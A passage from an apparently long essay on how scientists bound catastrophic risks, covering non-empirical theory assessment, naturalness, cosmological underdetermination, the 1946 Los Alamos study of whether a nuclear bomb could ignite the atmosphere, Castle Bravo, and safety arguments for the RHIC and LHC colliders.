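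This shows that Dawid's method does not support every theory whose supporters claim it has no rivals. It is weaker evidence that the method picks out true theories, since De Baerdemaeker and Dawid start from the majority view among cosmologists. Their criticism also creates a difficulty for string theory. Loop quantum gravity is a known rival, and string theorists exclude it mainly because it does not unify the forces. Unless they can show that a theory that unifies the forces is more likely to be viable, their argument has the same fault as the argument for MOND.

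### Naturalness and the lesson of the LHC

Supersymmetry was popular largely because of a principle called naturalness. In many calculations, quantum effects add a contribution to the Higgs boson's mass that grows with the energy at which new physics begins. If no new physics appeared below the Planck energy, two enormous numbers would have to cancel to more than thirty digits to leave the small observed mass. *The Higgs boson, naturalness, and the Universe* (2026) describes how this argument led physicists to look for new particles just above the Fermi scale, the energy of a few hundred GeV that is typical of the weak force. It also questions the inference, because physicists can formulate the theory without infinities, which removes the need for this cancellation.

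Naturalness is a useful test of Dawid's meta-inductive argument because it had earlier successes. Physicists used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark before its discovery. But *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that these successes came from a narrower principle, because in each case physicists could use a definite symmetry to work out how sensitive one quantity was to another. The record supports arguments of that kind, but not the broader feeling that a theory with finely balanced numbers must be wrong. Dawid's argument can therefore defend only the part of naturalness that nobody disputed.

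The broader principle of naturalness still has defenders. *It's all in your head* (2026) answers critics who say that naturalness makes sense only if some random process chose the constants of nature. Probabilities can instead express physicists' uncertainty about the constants, and a theory that needs an exact balance then loses credibility by ordinary Bayesian reasoning. This removes the need for a random process, but the result still depends on which values physicists considered likely beforehand. Past successes support those expectations only if the expectations were part of what succeeded.

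### Rivals that no observation can separate

Cosmology often has too many theories rather than too few. In *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, Wolf and Read (2025) examine models of inflation, a proposed burst of accelerating expansion just after the universe began, and of dark energy, which is whatever is making the expansion accelerate now. Physicists can model either one with a field that fills space, and each model gives a different formula for the field's energy.

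Most of the evidence about inflation comes from two numbers. One describes how the strength of density ripples in the early universe varies with their size. The other, *r*, is the strength of gravitational waves from that time relative to the density ripples. Cosmologists once hoped that measuring both would identify the right model. But they have not detected the gravitational waves, and several families of models can fit the density ripples even with *r* far too small for any planned instrument to measure.

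For dark energy, the important quantity is *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Cosmologists usually describe its history as

*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to its size today. If dark energy is constant, *w*₀ is −1 and *w*ₐ is 0. Recent results from the DESI survey of galaxies favour a changing *w*, with a statistical significance of about four sigma. If they hold up, they will rule out a constant but leave many kinds of changing field.

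Wolf and Read compare two of these. In a simple version of the "hilltop" model, a field φ has the energy *V*₀(1 − φ²/4*f*²), where *V*₀ and *f* are constants. In the pseudo-Nambu–Goldstone model, it has the energy ½*V*₀[1 + cos(φ/*f*)]. Near φ = 0 the cosine formula expands to *V*₀(1 − φ²/4*f*² + φ⁴/48*f*⁴ − …), so the two differ only by very small terms. Even at φ = *f*/2 they differ by only about 0.1 per cent. Observations of the universe so far cover only this early part of the field's motion. Later the hilltop energy becomes negative and the universe collapses, whereas the cosine energy never falls below zero and the acceleration ends without a collapse.

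This underdetermination is permanent, because cosmologists can always adjust the models to bring their predictions closer together. Wolf and Read think other kinds of observation will almost certainly not help, since cosmologists can measure only a few broad features of dark energy and inflation. That claim is less certain than the mathematics, because it depends on a forecast about future astronomy as well as a result about models. Wolf and Read reply that evidence of anything more exotic would require more complicated theories, which would have even more ways to fit the data.

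Wolf and Read consider three responses. Cosmologists could choose one model for its theoretical virtues, keep only what the competing models have in common, or look for a richer theory that includes them all. The last two add another theory to the list, so they help only if there is a separate reason, such as simplicity or unity, to prefer the new theory. Physicists often keep the common part by using an effective field theory, which describes a system only to the accuracy and over the range of energies that matter. Wolf and Read think this can remove some of the underdetermination, but that a serious problem remains.

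Dawid's arguments cannot remove this uncertainty either. Under the no-alternatives theorem, two theories count as rivals only if future experiments could distinguish their predictions. If no experiment can distinguish the hilltop model from the cosine model, they count as one theory, and we still would not know whether the universe will collapse even if a perfect search found no other theory.

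## Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had to decide whether the bomb's heat could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and kill everything on Earth. They could not test this safely, and nobody had measured how readily the nuclei in air react with one another. They assumed a faster reaction than they thought possible and calculated that the air would still cool. This is a bounding argument, like the one showing that radioactive heat could not bring Kelvin's estimate close to the Earth's true age. It can justify great confidence without an accurate prediction, as long as the real values cannot be worse than the assumed ones.

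### Teller's question in 1942

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California. They hoped that a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, could heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen nuclei in air fuse, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Each fusion would release energy, and if that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread.

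Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe meanwhile calculated that two nitrogen nuclei were "incredibly unlikely" to react. He remembered Teller and Oppenheimer accepting this quickly. But Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

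Nitrogen nuclei are hard to fuse because they carry positive charges and repel each other. They need a collision energy of 8 to 9 MeV (million electronvolts) to touch. Slower nuclei can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier it lacks the energy to overcome, but the chance drops steeply as the energy falls. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In 1942 nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, so Bethe had to rely on theory.

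### How hot a bomb makes the air

Bethe (1946) later pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a real bomb's inert parts weigh many times more than its nuclear explosive, so the surrounding air or water gets much less hot than the explosive. The air or water reaches about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even at that higher temperature, protons would take several million years to use up the carbon in the Sun, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.

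For nitrogen the gap is far wider. In the theory that George Gamow and Teller used for reactions in stars, the rate at which nitrogen nuclei fuse in a hot gas contains the factor

exp(−48 / ∛*T*)

where *T* is the temperature in MeV. One MeV corresponds to 11.6 billion degrees, so a million degrees is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ MeV and the factor is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Allowing for the size of the nuclei changes the exponent somewhat, but the whole atmosphere contains only about 10⁴⁴ nuclei.

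Bethe also considered resonances, which are energies at which nuclei react much more readily than usual. He found that even with the strongest possible resonance, the reaction would fall short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten. Stars also provided a natural experiment, because they contain plenty of the elements found in air and water. If these elements reacted readily at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would use them up or produce much more energy than they do. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers know the temperatures inside stars from theory.

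### The report of August 1946

In a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller asked a harder question: whether there was any temperature at which air could burn, even one far higher than any existing bomb could produce. They said they exaggerated the danger wherever their knowledge was uncertain.

They began by choosing the most dangerous reaction. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can merge into one silicon nucleus, but this is rare, and much of the energy leaves as gamma rays that do not heat the air. More often the nuclei rearrange and throw out a particle. The most energetic reaction of this kind produces magnesium and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus:

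¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV, although many release less.

Next they needed a reaction rate. They took the cross section to be 2 barns, roughly the area within which two nitrogen nuclei touch, which means that every contact leads to fusion. In one version of the calculation they kept this value at all energies, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. In the other they reduced it at low energies to allow for tunnelling. The energy gained each second per nitrogen nucleus is

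gain = ½ *N*⟨σ*v*⟩*Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ the cross section, *v* the relative speed of two nuclei and *Q* the energy per reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas, and the half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei. With a constant 2 barns, the gain comes to 420,000 × √*T* MeV per second.

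They also checked whether hydrogen could make ignition more likely, since an explosion at sea would raise steam. The cross section for a proton reacting with a nitrogen nucleus is smaller, about 1 barn at most, so these reactions could not add significantly to the gain. The particles released by nitrogen fusion could not either, because experiments had already found that neutrons and alpha particles react with nitrogen with cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn, even at the resonances.

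They compared this gain with the energy that the air loses as radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and electrons emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. Cooler electrons radiate less, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to calculate the electron temperature for each temperature of the nuclei.

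They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction stops. At the lower temperatures they considered, the factor is in the thousands when tunnelling is included. It falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (116 billion degrees). At 10 MeV, fusion supplies at most about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus, and radiation removes more than 2 million.

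### Why the real margin was larger than 1.6

The safety factor of 1.6 compares an exaggerated gain with the loss at a temperature about 100,000 times higher than Bethe's figure for the air around a bomb, so such a small factor does not mean that any bomb came close to igniting the air.

Heating air to that temperature would take an impossibly large bomb. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller hot region would lose them before they could heat it. A sphere with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the total is 6 × 10³² MeV, or about 23,000 megatons of TNT. The first bomb released about 0.02 megatons. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air in this way.

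If a reaction did start, Compton scattering would also impede it after it had travelled roughly a hundred metres. X-rays crossing such a large region would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of the electrons' energy.

The calculation assumes that radiation escapes, which is not always true. Wiescher and Langanke note that the fireball of the first test was opaque and held its heat in. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also addressed this case, with an argument that doesn't depend on the cross section. Heating trapped radiation to a high temperature takes an enormous amount of energy. Its energy per unit volume is *aT*⁴, where *a* is a constant of nature and *T* is now in degrees. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused and none of the energy escaped, it would release about 5.7 × 10¹⁴ ergs. Setting this equal to *aT*⁴ gives about 17 million degrees, which is far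 too cool for nitrogen to keep fusing.

### What the bound takes for granted

The air can ignite only if the energy gain exceeds the energy loss. The main calculation therefore sets an upper limit on the gain. If that limit is below the loss, the air cannot ignite, whatever the true gain is. This conclusion depends on the limit being correct and the list of dangerous reactions being complete.

Physicists had good reason to worry about the ceiling, because nuclear reactions had surprised them before. Deuterium fuses with tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, about 100 times as readily as with itself. Chadwick and Reed (2024) write in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* that theory gave no reason to expect this in 1942, and that physicists found the resonance responsible only later in the war. A similar surprise for nitrogen at 10 MeV would have eliminated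 a margin of 1.6.

Quantum theory makes such a surprise very unlikely. A resonance can raise a cross section far above the area of the nuclei only when the nuclei's wavelength is large compared with their size. Two nitrogen nuclei colliding at 10 MeV have a wavelength less than half the distance at which they touch, so 2 barns is close to the maximum the theory allows. Bethe had already allowed for the strongest possible resonance at the much lower energies that bombs produce.

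Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they left open "the distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They ruled out the dangerous temperatures only for bombs of roughly the size then under consideration, and they warned that a bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would waste less energy as radiation. They wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

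Before the underwater bomb test planned for 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a more general worry in a letter to Bethe. He wrote that even the best human intellect lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in new territory. This is the problem of unconceived alternatives, and it remains whatever cross section a calculation assumes. Bethe could reply only that the collisions took place at energies below those physicists normally used in the laboratory, where well-tested theory applied. This is a strong reply because the energy of each collision was familiar, even though the scale of a bomb's heat was new.

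### Oak Ridge and the later tests

Experimental data came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters directly why anyone wanted the data. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. The true gain was therefore lower than the ceiling, and the true safety factor was higher than 1.6.

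Attempts to build a hydrogen bomb gave further evidence that a nuclear explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Bethe and his colleagues thought that a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but they later found this very difficult. Air should be even harder to ignite, because nitrogen nuclei repel each other much more strongly than deuterium nuclei do.

In 1961 the Soviet Union showed that a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested, could explode above the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya without igniting the atmosphere. The explosion did not test the calculation near 10 MeV, because it released less than a four-hundredth of the energy needed to heat the 57-metre sphere. The result also could not justify earlier decisions to test, because only people who had survived could observe it.

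In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California, asked how different the Earth would have to be for a nuclear detonation to spread. They found that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does. This is more informative than simply stating that ignition is impossible, because it shows how wrong our knowledge of the Earth would have to be for ignition to happen.

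### What physicists knew before the first test

Teller and Konopinski's report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Some popular accounts wrongly say it was completed six months before the test. The report may follow similar reasoning to earlier work, which included a 1942 calculation by Bethe and apparently an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. But the decision to go ahead with Trinity cannot have depended on the published safety factor of 1.6 unless someone had already calculated it.

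The people involved differed in confidence. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at Trinity and that he worried only that part of the bomb might not work. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was so stunned by the length of the flash that for a moment he thought it had. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to promote the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to overstate the earlier uncertainty.

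The best-known number in the story is much less reliable. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, in a passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had proved greater than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

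The radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, and Bethe rejected it, saying that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Neither Bethe's 1946 article nor the Los Alamos report contains a probability of disaster, and it would be a strange coincidence if a calculation had given almost exactly the limit that Compton was prepared to accept. The figure may be a garbled memory of that limit.

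Bethe was right that a bounding argument does not produce a probability of three in a million. But Ord and colleagues point out that even a claim of impossibility holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so Bethe could be certain of the result only if he was certain of the argument. Compton had more reason for doubt than Bethe did, since by Bethe's account Compton had not seen the calculations. The argument could be demonstrated to the few people allowed to study it. Everyone else had Bethe's public article, but the detailed report remained secret until 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

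### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The usual explanation involves the bomb's lithium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two stable forms, lithium-6 and the much commoner lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. According to the usual story, the designers left out the tritium that lithium-7 would also produce. The two reactions are:

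⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + 4.8 MeV

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n − 2.5 MeV

Here n is a neutron and ³H is tritium. The second reaction absorbs energy, so it needs a fast neutron, but it also releases a slower neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6. Ord and colleagues describe this reaction as the decay of lithium-7 and say it supplied most of the explosion's energy, but lithium-7 does not decay and breaks up only when something hits it hard enough.

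A year before the test, the chemist Willard Libby had pointed out that lithium-7 also yields tritium. The General Advisory Committee (GAC) of the US Atomic Energy Commission was discussing a proposed $150 million plant for lithium-6, and the minutes, GAC (1953), show that Libby wanted the lithium-7 cross section measured before anyone built the plant. In March 1954, the month of the test, a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of 0.05 barns for one form of the reaction. By July the laboratory had raised its figure to 0.325 barns, close to the modern value.

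Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the usual story is false, even though it seems to fit the facts perfectly. Modern computer simulations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood. They do not publish the simulations, so outsiders cannot check them. Still, agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than decades of people repeating an explanation because it sounded right.

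### Bounds and best estimates

The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, which uses the most likely value for each quantity, so the true yield could be higher or lower. The actual yield was between 1.9 and 3.75 times the prediction. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had used their best estimate of the gain, an error that large would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. They used an upper limit instead, so most ordinary errors in their knowledge of nitrogen would have meant that the air was safer than they calculated.

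To set an upper limit on Bravo's yield in the same way, the designers would have had to choose the highest credible value for every uncertain quantity. Libby's remark shows that they could have done this for lithium-7. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, this would not have helped much, because the main error was elsewhere. Using the worst value for one quantity does not protect against a mistake in another that everyone has treated as known.

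Ord and colleagues distinguish conservative estimates, which use the most extreme values compatible with the data, from robust ones, which can withstand errors in the theory, the model or the calculation. The safety factor alone is only conservative, because a missing reaction or a mistake in the radiation formula could have eliminated its margin of 1.6. The wider case against ignition is robust because its three parts rely on different facts, so a single error in the nitrogen cross section could not overturn them all. Bethe's argument depends on how cool the air stays, the energy needed for the 57-metre sphere depends on how far alpha particles travel, and the limit on trapped radiation depends on how much energy hot radiation holds.

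## Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the planet. The fear returned in 2008, before CERN started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Bethe had judged the danger of a burning atmosphere from the known behaviour of nitrogen, but the feared collider disasters involved objects that nobody had ever seen. Physicists therefore relied heavily on evidence from similar collisions that already happen in nature.

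Critics described three possible disasters. The first was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The second involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. It might eventually turn the Earth into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei.

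The third was a microscopic black hole that failed to evaporate, settled inside the Earth and swallowed it.

### Collisions in nature

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons and heavier nuclei, and some have far more energy than any accelerator can provide. When a cosmic ray of energy *E* hits a proton at rest, most of that energy goes into forward motion, and only about √(2*Emc*²) is available to make new particles, where *mc*² is the proton's rest energy, 0.94 GeV. To match the LHC's 14,000 GeV, a cosmic ray needs about 10⁸ GeV.

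CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimates that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² hits. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

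This cosmic-ray argument uses collisions that have already happened in nature as the experiment. Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied it to vacuum decay in 1983. A bubble of decayed vacuum that formed anywhere within our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, would already have destroyed us. According to Brookhaven's safety report (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*), Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of heavy nuclei have occurred in that region. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, which puts the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

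### Fast strangelets and slow ones

The argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes, because any made in a collider could be moving much more slowly than those made by cosmic rays. Anything a cosmic ray makes by hitting the Moon flies onwards at nearly the speed of light, much as a lorry that hits a parked car pushes the wreckage down the road. A collider's beams have equal and opposite momentum, so their products can be almost at rest, like the wreckage when two identical lorries crash head-on.

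Dar and colleagues worked out that a fast strangelet would probably hit a nucleus and break up long before it stopped. One moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving, and would stop within the equivalent of about a centimetre of water. The Moon could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if RHIC's strangelets were deadly.

To find slow strangelets in nature, Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space. Let *p* be the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet.

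1. Slow strangelets from these collisions would build up in interstellar gas for about 10 billion years. The gas that forms a star like the Sun would then contain about 10¹⁶*p* of them on average.
2. Each contaminated star would turn into strange matter and explode rather like a supernova. A galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars a year in this way.
3. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. If strangelets caused fewer than half that number, or 0.0025 a year, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹.
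4. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion, per year.

The calculation deliberately makes several worst-case assumptions, such as that only the heaviest nuclei can make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above. Using equally cautious assumptions, Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin for lead collisions at the LHC would be about 53,000 times smaller, because cosmic rays of the required energy are rarer. This raises the upper limit to roughly one in 10,000 per year. They recommended finding a better argument before those experiments began.

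The RHIC bound also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that the supernova bound "evaporates" if a strangelet lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decays before it could reach a new star. Such a strangelet, if made at RHIC, might still live long enough to do harm. They put more trust in theory. A disaster would require four things, each of which they thought unlikely: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps must be at least nearly stable, the stable form must have a negative charge, and a hot collision must produce such a lump.

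### Kent on the size of the bounds

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that the numbers in the safety studies were less reassuring than the studies claimed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004), he stressed that the numbers are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. But he argued that if the case for safety rests entirely on a limit, people should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Dar and colleagues' limit over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which means 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". Kent also compared the limit with British rules on nuclear waste, which would imply that the risk of killing everyone must be less than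 about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The acceptable level of risk depends partly on values, but Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that their limit of two in a billion per year made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At that rate, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/*e*, or 63 per cent.

The first version of the Brookhaven report described a limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how this mistake might have arisen. On the report's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number would be only one. The Moon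 would then have had a 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, chance of surviving, so its existence is little evidence against a risk of that size. Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring words after Kent's criticism and said that they had relied on the theoretical arguments all along.

Combining theory with evidence from space should give more confidence than either does alone. But Kent warned that the two are not independent, because physicists also need theory to work out what cosmic rays would have done. A mistake about how strangelets behave could weaken both arguments.

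### Why survival can be poor evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be gone, but any remaining observers would find that their own planet had survived, just as observers in a safe universe would. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so survival does not favour either hypothesis. This bias, called observation selection, arises because only survivors can examine the record.

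The problem does not affect evidence from objects whose destruction people could have watched from a safe distance. Dar and colleagues' bound avoids it because astronomers can see supernovae in other galaxies. The Moon is a less clear case, since the energy released if it turned into strange matter might have killed everyone on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the other planets have not collapsed and that many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This is good evidence against strangelets and black holes, but not against vacuum decay, because a bubble of vacuum decay would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

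Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how rare vacuum decay must be. If regions of space are destroyed at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* after the Big Bang is *e*^(−*t*/τ). If destruction were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to survive that long than to survive for 5 billion years. Using an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, Tegmark and Bostrom found with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

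The natural risk is therefore below about 10⁻⁹ per year. According to the Brookhaven report, nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. This puts the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a planet's date of formation gives no information about the risk of most disasters. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If the danger is constant, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years whenever it formed. In their version of 18 December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date only for vacuum decay, which can also destroy a region before its planets exist. Kent also noted that under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, which would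 raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

For vacuum decay, however, the ratio of natural collisions to collider collisions is much larger. Hut and Rees's 10⁴⁷ collisions over roughly 10¹⁰ years average about 10³⁷ a year, compared with 2 × 10¹⁰ a year at RHIC. If the natural risk is below 10⁻⁹ per year, the risk from RHIC is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ per year. Tegmark and Bostrom had found a real gap in the original reasoning, but correcting for it hardly changes the result.

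### Three arguments about black holes

According to general relativity, gravity between particles is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. But some theories add extra dimensions of space that make gravity strong at short distances, and if one of these theories is right, the LHC might make many black holes. Physicists expected such black holes to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation directly. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examines what would happen if they did not evaporate.

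Their first argument is that the black holes would decay. Several derivations of Hawking radiation rest on different assumptions and reach the same result. Quantum theory also implies, more generally, that an object formed from ordinary particles can turn back into them unless a conservation law forbids it. No known conservation law would stop these black holes from decaying, and their natural lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

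If microscopic black holes turned out to be stable, most would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, and electric forces would have stopped the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun still exist, so charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. Both processes depend on similar quantum effects, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which the first happens without the second.

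Their third argument assumes that this happens too. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival is no longer evidence of safety. One made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth to capture, although most would escape. The growth of a captured black hole would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first.

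If the crossover distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, the existence of old white dwarfs rules out the danger. A white dwarf, the extremely dense remains of a star, could stop even a fast, neutral black hole. The black hole would then consume it in much less than a billion years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs older than that. Every possible distance falls under at least one of these two results, and distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall under both. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

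Giddings and Mangano made a bounding argument. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also assumed that the highest-energy cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons of the same energy would.

The first published challenge came within months, when Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, proposed a black hole that radiates weakly at first, survives long enough to grow, and then gives off energy as fast as it absorbs matter. Its output would be about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second. That would devastate the Earth but be too faint to notice in a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga had used the ordinary relation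 between a black hole's mass and radius where it does not apply. They calculated that the correct output was about a tenth of a microwatt, smaller by a factor of 10²³.

Plaga also noted that the white-dwarf calculation leaves out the lightest black holes, whose behaviour nobody can predict reliably. These might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Giddings and Mangano's short reply does not address this, so the third argument still has a gap. The gap matters only if black holes are both stable and neutral, which would mean the first two arguments had already failed.

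### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful safety argument can contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues, whose distinction between theory, model and calculation helped explain Kelvin's error, used the LHC as their main example. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that gives the risk as one in a billion has given only P(*X* | *A*), the probability if its argument is sound. The full probability is

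P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. If the report had given a risk of 10 per cent, the same doubt would have barely changed the estimate.

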